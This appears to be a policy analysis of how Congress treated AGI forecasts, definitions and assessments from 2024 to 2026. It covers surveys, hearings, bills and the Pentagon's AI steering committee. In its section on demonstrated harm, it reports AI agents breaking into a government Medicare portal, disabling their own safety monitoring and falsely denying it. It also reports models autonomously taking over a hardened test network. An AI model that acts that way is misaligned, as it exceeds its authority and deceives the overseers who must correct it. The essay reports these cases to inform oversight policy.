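Congress could find forecasts about AGI in public sources. When the House task force finished its report in December 2024, an unusually large survey of AI researchers had been public for eleven months, and witnesses at two open Senate hearings had discussed when AGI might arrive. Yet the senators gave no date for AGI in their roadmap, and the House members left the term out of their glossary. Whether either group made a mistake depends on what people could reasonably have expected in 2024 as well as on what happened afterwards.

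### What AI researchers expected

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. About 15% of those invited took part. That is normal for a large expert survey, but people who think a lot about AI's future may have been more likely to answer.

The survey's main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, which Grace and colleagues defined as unaided machines doing "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This standard is stricter than most definitions of AGI, which a system could meet by matching people at all office work even if it couldn't wire a house. Anyone who accepts the survey's dates should therefore expect AGI at the same time or earlier.

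The combined answers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey in 2022 had put the 50% date at 2060, so the date moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

These dates reflect the spread of opinion in the field and aren't necessarily what a typical researcher believes. Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. If one researcher is certain that the machines will exist by 2030 and another is certain that they won't, the average for 2030 is 50%, though neither researcher gave that probability.

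Question wording also affected the answers. Researchers who chose a year for each probability put the 50% date 17 years away, while those who chose a probability for each year put it 34 years away. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116. Grace and colleagues couldn't fully explain why two such similar-sounding questions produced such different dates. A senator could have quoted either 2027 or 2116 from the same survey, depending on whether the aim was to alarm colleagues or calm them.

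That was a good reason for Congress to avoid a single date, but it didn't justify leaving out a range. The senators wanted committees to assess AGI's likelihood and the magnitude of its risks, and the survey, published four months before the roadmap, gave rough estimates of both. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out extremely badly in the long run, for example through human extinction, and 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance. The committees could have used those figures as a starting point for debate.

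### What witnesses told the Judiciary subcommittee

Three AI experts spoke differently about timing when they testified before Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee on July 25, 2023, according to the U.S. Senate's official record. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, talked mostly about biological weapons. He said that AI tools could already supply some of the steps missing from textbooks, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that they would supply all of them. Bengio said that many leading researchers, himself included, had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away and now thought it could come "within a few years or decades". Russell said that many researchers saw AGI "on the horizon", but he gave no date.

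Such testimony can lose its caveats when legislators restate it. In the questioning that followed, published by Hendrix (2023) in *Transcript*, Blumenthal told the witnesses that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away", though none of them had said so. Bengio answered that it might take a few years or a couple of decades, because research is "impossible to predict". Amodei expected truly autonomous models to arrive later than the biological risks, though perhaps not much later, and urged Congress to have safeguards against the biological risks in place by 2025 or 2026.

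The subcommittee returned to the subject on September 17, 2024, between the roadmap and the House report. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, wrote that many of the scientists and engineers trying to build AGI at the leading companies expected to succeed within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three years, though outsiders often treated AGI as science fiction or marketing.

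In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, thought it plausible that a company could build AGI "in as little as three years". He used OpenAI's definition, which requires highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. His most vivid evidence was a new OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in an international programming competition, for which its predecessor would not have qualified. The result is impressive, but contest problems come with clear instructions and a correct answer, both of which much paid work lacks.

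These witnesses were not a representative sample. Amodei ran an AI company, Toner had left OpenAI's board after its dispute with Altman, and Saunders had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI. The title of the 2024 hearing included the phrase "Insiders' Perspectives" (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Still, the dates they gave overlap with those from the survey, which covered thousands of researchers with no such history.

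Toner also admitted that there was no good neutral way to decide which experts were right about the pace of progress. She drew a different conclusion from this than the House task force did, arguing that a "wait and see" policy was inadequate because companies would keep building more capable systems without waiting for scientists to agree. She recommended measures that would be useful whether AGI came early or late, such as requiring developers to disclose their safety tests and real-world incidents, licensing independent auditors and protecting whistleblowers. None of these measures requires a definition of AGI. House members had access to this advice, and Toner also spoke at their panel on open models.

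### Which forecasts have come due

Only some of these forecasts can be checked yet.

| Forecast | Date given | What events to December 2026 can show |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues: machines better and cheaper at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Little, since a 10% chance is compatible with either result |
| Amodei: a substantial risk that AI could supply every missing step for biological attacks | 2025–2026 | A good deal, since the period is nearly over |
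| Bengio: human-level AI | A few years or decades | Almost nothing, because the range is so wide |
| Toner, on company insiders: AGI | 10–20 years for many, 1–3 for some | Something about the shortest estimates only |
| Saunders: AGI | Plausible from September 2027 | Nothing yet |

Progress on particular tasks is easier to compare with expectations. The largest error was in AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics, in which Congress had no part. The researchers' combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems fit for top journals within 22 years, or by about 2045. It gave the same chance of solving long-standing open problems, such as those with a Millennium Prize, within 27 years, or by about 2050.

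AI reached both milestones in 2026. In December an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, by finding a counterexample. A formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

OpenAI reported more successes in October, when it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* Mowshowitz (October 2026) wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on fewer than one in ten, which is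 still far more than the researchers of 2023 had expected so soon.

The same researchers also named jobs they thought would be among the last to be automated, and the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical," with 91 answers. They misjudged which work is hard for AI, at least for work whose results a computer can check, so a legislator who relied entirely on expert opinion would also have been surprised.

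The forecasters came closer on software. In 2023 they gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing site from scratch by 2028. By late 2026 AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and some projects are much larger. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude.

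A translation like that is unusually easy to check, because the new program should do what the old one does. Agents do worse when quality is partly a matter of judgement. The benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a change written by AI. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported that its own Fable 5.2 scored highest in its comparison, at 49.1%.

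Neither congressional group forecast when AI would do such things, so none of this proves a forecast of theirs wrong. But by January 2024, expert forecasts had just shifted by 13 years between two surveys, which already showed that any assumption about AI's abilities needed regular checking. Neither group set a date for doing that.

### Augmenting jobs or replacing them

The House members came closest to a testable prediction when they said they expected generative AI to augment most jobs rather than replace them. According to Kudrin and colleagues, they also cited an estimate that 40% of American workers would need new skills within three years, or by about the end of 2027. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group had been less specific. Its introduction warned that AI might alter the workforce "in the short-term and long-term".

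Two years on, the prediction looks right. Census Bureau figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) show that a quarter of US businesses use AI, although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. AI can hardly have replaced most jobs if three-quarters of businesses don't use it. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, November 2026) found that 16% of employees used AI daily in the third quarter. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before.

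But these figures are better evidence against mass replacement than for augmentation, because slow adoption limits both. Where firms use AI heavily, the two can be hard to tell apart. For example, GitHub rebuilt the software behind its coding agent in about three and a half months, with one engineer doing most of the work and others in support. That engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, by Engineer's Codex (November 2026). AI augmented that engineer, but whether it also replaced the rest of the team depends on whether GitHub would otherwise have hired them or never started such an expensive project.

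The members were also writing about generative AI, the technology of 2024, and their prediction has little bearing on a system that could do most cognitive work. It was a good forecast for the first two years, but it was risky as the only scenario in a workforce plan. The job displacement figures that the senators wanted would have been an easy way to notice if the prediction was failing.

### Waiting for demonstrated harm

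The House report advised focusing on demonstrable harms when addressing fake images, and its supporters treated that advice as a broader principle. Events since 2024 support the principle in biology but count against it in computer security.

Amodei's warning about biology now looks early, at least for novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Knowing the steps is evidently not enough to carry them out. If Congress had imposed strict licences in 2024 because it expected any novice to be dangerous by 2025, it would have acted on a forecast that this trial doesn't support.

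The trial can't settle the question for newer models or for people with some training. According to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, by September 2026 Anthropic was treating that model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the one for known weapons. In November it judged that the stronger Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump. A company's decision to take precautions is much weaker evidence of danger than a trial would be.

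In computer security, the predicted abilities arrived quickly. Saunders told senators in 2024 that AGI might carry out cyberattacks on its own. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models took over a simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. A model had first beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network only in April.

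The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to attack. But the models made this progress between April and December, which is less time than Congress usually takes to pass a major bill.

AI agents have caused real incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face that Hawley and Blumenthal cited. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October. In one, an agent broke into an Australian government Medicare portal. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the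 company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Witnesses had anticipated such behaviour in 2023. Amodei told the subcommittee that early attempts to turn chatbots into agents were not very effective but might be "a taste of the future". Russell wanted a mandatory kill switch for any system that broke into other computers. A legislator could fairly have called both concerns speculative at the time.

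Waiting for demonstrated harm works only if evidence of the harm reaches the people who are waiting for it. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, by Information Age (November 2026), reports that the breach took place in June but Australia's government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor, and people who prefer to wait can point out that the warnings came before any catastrophe.

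Congress knew about that weakness. At the 2023 hearing, Blumenthal observed that AI companies seemed to have no duty to report failures of this kind. According to Hendrix's transcript, Amodei replied that he saw no important trade-off between such a duty and innovation, and Russell said that reporting had to come before any system of recalls. A reporting rule would have suited the House task force's incremental method well, since it restricts no product and supplies the evidence that small steps depend on. Declining to regulate speculative harms in 2024 was reasonable, but even without foreseeing the events of 2026, it was much harder to justify doing so with no reliable way to learn when those harms were no longer speculative.

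### AGI as something to monitor

The senators treated AGI as distant in practice, though they did not call it distant in their two passages on it. They asked for it to be studied but set no deadline, and they discussed it at a forum that Schumer had introduced as a session on long-term risks.

The senators' uncertainty was justified. Bengio's range ran from a few years to a few decades, and the survey's dates shifted by 17 years depending on how the question was asked. But the senators should have set a deadline for a study of AGI. A study costs very little by the standards of the federal budget, so Congress would lose almost nothing by commissioning one early, even if AGI takes until 2047. Without a study, members could find themselves writing emergency laws in 2027 about something they have never examined. Even a 10% chance of AGI arriving that early was enough to justify a deadline of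 a year or two. This was already true in May 2024, so leaving out the deadline was a poor decision at the time.

The senators asked for closer monitoring only of AGI that adversaries might build, but the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach and the weakened monitoring all involved an American company's agents. Intelligence agencies that watched only foreign laboratories would have missed all three. Later events better support the senators' concern about adversaries, because a system that can take over a hardened network for $168 would also be valuable to a hostile government.

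### Do institutions set the pace?

The best recent argument for the House approach is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect rapid progress to continue, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

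The evidence from 2026 fits both claims fairly well. AI settled a decades-old problem in mathematics, while most American businesses still did not use it. Its code passed automatic tests more easily than it satisfied human maintainers. If Kapoor and his co-authors are right, much of the work will be changing hospitals, schools and courts, so agencies that know their own fields will matter a great deal, as the House members assumed.

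They still see reasons for Congress to be concerned. They want institutional reform, describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. That automation could happen inside a few companies without the rest of the economy adopting the technology first.

The argument is also much stronger for AI's benefits and its effects on jobs than for attacks that use AI. A hospital has to retrain its staff, renegotiate contracts and satisfy regulators before AI changes how it treats patients, while an attacker needs only a capable model and a badly defended target.

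## Whether Congress has defined and assessed AGI since 2024

The Senate roadmap asked committees to define AGI, estimate its likelihood and the severity of its risks, and develop a policy framework based on the answers. Congress has since passed a law that orders senior defence officials to prepare for AGI, but the law does not define the term. The officials' report is due on January 31, 2027, and may contain a partial assessment. Congress returned to the subject in September 2026 but could not agree on a framework, and some members now want new committees to write one.

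### The definition Congress left out

In July 2025 Mike Rounds, one of the roadmap's four authors, introduced a bill to create a steering committee on AGI in the Defense Department. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025), defines AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems designed for specific tasks.

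A revised version became law on December 18, 2025, as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law. It gives the panel a new name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, and no longer includes Rounds's definition. The final text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), uses the term AGI four times. It defines artificial intelligence and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI.

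The law gives orders only to the Pentagon, which can choose its own definition of AGI, so members may have thought they didn't need to supply one. The Pentagon's choice could determine what its officials report. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) uses IBM's description of AGI as able to match or exceed people "across any task". That standard is much harder to meet than Rounds's "most cognitive tasks". With the same evidence, officials could tell Congress that AGI was still distant under IBM's wording or close under Rounds's.

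Other members have defined AGI or avoided the need to. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, defines it in her draft bill, according to her office's summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. A House draft, described in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office, relies on terms such as "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk", which don't require comparing a machine with a person.

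### Testing the definitions on one model

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act defines superintelligence by three conditions. Under the U.S. Senate's text of the bill, a system qualifies if it meets all three or could easily be modified to do so. The bill's testing requirements depend on training compute, so the definition affects only what the Energy Department would study.

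Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition between their summary of September 3, 2026, and the bill they published on September 23. The summary covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. Stan reports that the bill instead covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, so one that only equalled people would fall outside this part of the ban. The bill also covers any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

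The bill's third test is much wider. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and reports that the bill lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them, including inside a company. So Casar was right to tell reporters that the bill bans such systems, though a company might still keep a model if it could remove the trait.

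The table applies these texts to GPT-6.2 Astra, the OpenAI model that took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardened test network.

| Text | Condition | GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (all three required) | Works autonomously for long stretches, in open-ended environments, towards broad objectives | Partly shown; it took over the network unaided, but had one narrow goal |
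| | Matches or exceeds people in most domains or tasks | Cannot be tested as written |
| | Could potentially modify its own functions in ways that might escape human control | Perhaps met, because the wording is so loose |
| Sanders-Casar bill (any one is enough) | Beats people in most domains or tasks | Cannot be tested as written |
| | Could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Not shown; nobody can safely test the whole ability |
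| | Has at least one precursor trait | Probably met |
| Fiscal 2026 defence law | "Artificial general intelligence" | No condition to apply |

The phrase "most domains or tasks" is the hardest to apply, because neither pair of sponsors listed the tasks. A tester who chose a hundred problems in mathematics and programming might find that the model beat nearly everyone, while one who chose a hundred decisions that head teachers and hospital managers make in a typical month might find that it did much worse. Both could claim to have applied the law. Testers would also have to decide whether to compare the model with average people or with specialists.

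By contrast, the self-modification condition is too easy to meet. Hawley and Blumenthal require only that a system could "potentially" have this capacity and that the result could "plausibly" get around human control. Almost any good programming agent might qualify, since it can edit the software it runs on. This does little harm in their bill because a system must also meet the other two conditions.

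The precursor traits, such as the ability to deceive people, are easier to test. The first on the bill's list is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. When announcing the bill, its sponsors said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers", which is also a listed trait. Reason concluded that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies are developing now.

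The evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra mostly supports that conclusion. However, the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, so the test showed that it could break into computers but didn't show that it could get around restrictions first. On AI research, Reason cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, and the estimate concerns a different company's models.

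### Is AGI too vague for law?

These results support part of the claim that AGI is too vague for law. A court could not reliably decide whether GPT-6.2 Astra beats people in "most domains or tasks", yet the sponsors want to imprison people for up to 20 years partly on that basis. As Reason points out, the penalties would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids, so this definition might not survive.

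A vague definition does much less damage in a law that only orders a study. If Energy Department scientists had to report on how close AI was to superintelligence, they could choose a list of tasks, publish it and let others criticise it, and a bad choice would not carry a prison sentence. Rounds's definition would have been good enough for the Pentagon's steering committee, whose members could have refined it as they worked.

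Sanders and Casar face a harder choice than Rounds did. The part of their bill that evaluators can test seems to cover models already in use, and nobody can test the parts that might exempt those models. The sponsors can reply that a ban has to take effect before superintelligence exists, because afterwards it may be too late. That is a good reason to regulate precursor traits, but not to leave a word like "greatly" undefined. Congress could instead tell companies what to measure by setting a threshold, such as a measured doubling in the speed of AI research, and let an agency revise it as testing improves.

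The sponsors' stated aim also differs from their definition. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Sanders said the bill would stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control". A system might beat people at most tasks and still follow their instructions, while a much less capable one might copy itself across the internet and resist deletion. If control is the concern, testing whether operators can stop a system would be more relevant than comparing it with human intelligence.

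### The Pentagon's steering committee

The law puts very senior defense officials on the AI Futures Steering Committee. The deputy secretary, who is the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, co-chairs it with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its members also include the second-in-command of each military service, four under secretaries, and the department's chief digital and AI officer.

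The text in AGORA requires the committee to write a policy for AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, including AI that approaches or achieves AGI. The committee must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, examine whether adversaries are pursuing it and plan defences against its use. It must meet at least every three months. Its report to the congressional defence committees may have a classified annex, but the deputy secretary must publish the rest.

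The forecasts the law requires partly meet the roadmap's request to assess AGI's likelihood. They must cover "multiple time horizons", which the senators did not ask for in 2024. But the law doesn't require a probability for any of those periods, so the committee could describe several promising technologies without saying how likely AGI is by 2030.

The law takes a narrower view of risk. The committee will study threats from adversaries and how AI might affect military commanders, including whether people could override it. The law doesn't require the committee to study mass unemployment or what would happen if an American company lost control of its AGI. But the final law emphasizes control more than Rounds's bill did. The Senate text of that bill covered how the Pentagon could pay for AGI through purchase commitments, loans or loan guarantees, which is closer to what the US-China commission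 wanted. The final law doesn't mention those methods, and it calls for technical and policy controls that would let people override AI.

Whether the committee will do the work well is much less certain. The Pentagon had until April 1, 2026 to create it, but Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, found no public sign by June 30 that it had done so. The law doesn't require an announcement, so the committee may have been meeting privately. But Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and it might meet only three or four times before the report is due.

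Basumallik and colleagues worried that busy principals would delegate the work to subordinates, who might write a report that met the legal requirements but put off the difficult disagreements. They also had some hope, because the Pentagon had used similar committees to speed up its work on software and autonomous systems, and because Senator Jim Banks had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March 2026 for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days.

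Hegseth's priorities may make a cautious report less likely. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who disagreed would have to say so in a report that his deputy secretary submits.

### Other attempts at an assessment

The same defence law also created a team to assess the AI models that the Pentagon uses. It has until June 2027 to finish its methods and until January 2028 to assess the major systems, by which time companies will have released many new models. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues noted that the department might restrict a very powerful system to far fewer users. The team could therefore miss the models most relevant to AGI.

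Early House and Senate drafts of the fiscal 2027 defence bill had provisions on adversaries' AI, autonomous weapons, AI agents and reporting AI incidents within the department. In their July survey, Basumallik and colleagues listed no successor to the steering committee, which expires on December 31, 2027. They noted that the committee will have 11 months left after its report is due, and urged Congress to use letters and hearings to keep it working during that time. The committee could use those months to update its forecasts.

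Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill would come closest to what the roadmap requested, because the Energy Department would collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control and help Congress determine AI's potential to reach superintelligence. The department would have to update its findings at least once a year for seven years. If Congress had passed the bill within three months of its introduction in September 2025, the first findings would have been due by the end of 2026.

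Instead, the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) reported that Blackburn, who chairs a subcommittee there, became a cosponsor in March 2026. The post said her support might be enough to get the bill considered, but warned that AI industry opposition could still stop it.

Congress also has its own research and audit staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes selected parts of the defence law and the issues they raise for Congress. Such a brief can help members supervise the Pentagon's work, but it does not forecast AGI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes and assesses new technologies, could produce a forecast if a committee asked for one. The senators did not give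 that office the AGI questions in their roadmap, but a committee chair could still do so by letter, without legislation.

### Why Congress stalled in September 2026

Pressure for a policy framework rose quickly in the second week of September. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, quit the industry on September 8 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later, Amodei urged AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).

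When Congress returned on September 14, the House had only four working days left before members went home to campaign. Schumer, by then the Senate minority leader, asked for a classified briefing for all senators on AI testing, cyberattacks and Chinese access to chips.

Both parties were divided. Among Republicans, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Speaker Mike Johnson said that emergency regulation would make the United States lose the race with China, and wanted members to meet AI executives instead. But Anna Paulina Luna of Florida called for a special session on AI. Among Democrats, Sanders's allies wanted a ban and a pause, while others preferred safety reviews or compulsory reporting of catastrophic risks. Senators from both parties were working on a bill about testing and reporting, but had not published a text.

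Divided committee responsibility was an obstacle, along with time and party politics. AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so responsibility for it is spread across committees that, as eNCA put it, "rarely move together". The same problem had led Schumer to set up the forums in 2023.

The lack of an agreed definition of AGI does not seem to have been a major cause. The members quoted by eNCA disagreed about whether and how quickly to restrict AI companies, not about which systems count as AGI. An agreed definition would have helped bill drafters, but it would not have changed Johnson's mind about China or given the House more days in session.

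### Plans for the Congress of 2027

Democrats will have majorities in both chambers of the Congress that convenes in January 2027. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI. That support is unusually strong, but people who want guardrails may disagree about any particular rule. Trump will still be able to veto bills, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him.

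#### Slotkin's joint committee

Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, wants a committee on AI safety with members from both parties and both chambers. Her model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. She told Time that the country has experience taking a dangerous new technology and "putting left and right limits around it".

The atomic energy committee is a good precedent for addressing the problem of scattered committees. Most joint committees can only study a subject, but it could also send bills to the House and Senate. An AI committee with the same power could define AGI, receive the Pentagon's report and draft legislation in response. But it would have to take that power from existing committees, whose chairs would probably resist.

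The atomic energy committee also had an easier task. In 1946 the federal government owned the country's nuclear weapons programme, so members could question the officials who ran it. Private companies build today's leading AI models, and an AI committee would need new laws or subpoenas to learn much of what those companies know. The atomic energy committee came to promote nuclear power as well as oversee it. Critics thought it too close to the industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A joint AI committee would concentrate expertise in a few members, which would also make it an obvious target for lobbyists.

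#### The House caucus

Two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, are starting the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Newsweek reported that it would be the first caucus in Congress to focus on the safety and security risks of advanced AI. Whitesides wants "smart, targeted solutions" rather than inaction or a ban on AI.

A caucus is easy to create because it needs no vote and takes no power from anyone. For the same reason, it can't hold back a bill or send one to the floor. The House task force also lacked these powers, and it stopped work after its report. If the caucus's members keep meeting, they can respond to new evidence and press committees to act on it.

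Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, doubts that any such group will achieve much. He wrote that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund politicians' campaigns, and that Congress won't "bite the hand that feeds it". His criticism applies to Slotkin's committee too. The concern is serious, but it doesn't explain why Congress also rejected things that AI companies wanted, such as a proposal to override state AI laws, which negotiators dropped shortly before they finished the fiscal 2026 defence law.

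#### A joint select committee on automated AI research

*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, proposes a committee with a narrower purpose. The think tank wants Congress to address the danger of AI that does AI research and development, a danger it considers "significant and time-sensitive". Select committees are usually temporary, so members might accept one more readily than a permanent committee that would compete with their own.

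The narrow subject would also be easier to investigate. Investigators could ask AI companies how much of their research AI already does and how much faster the work has become, then compare the answers over time. They would not have to decide whether a model is as intelligent as a person. Faster AI research would also be an early warning of AGI, whichever definition Congress eventually chose.

But a committee that looked only at AI research would overlook other dangers, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon without speeding up AI research. Both chambers would also have to agree to create the committee and then appoint its members and staff, which could take months. An existing committee could start sooner, which matters if the danger is as urgent as the think tank believes.

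In an interview released on November 11, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and said it might attract Republican support. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the bill he had written with Sanders. According to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.
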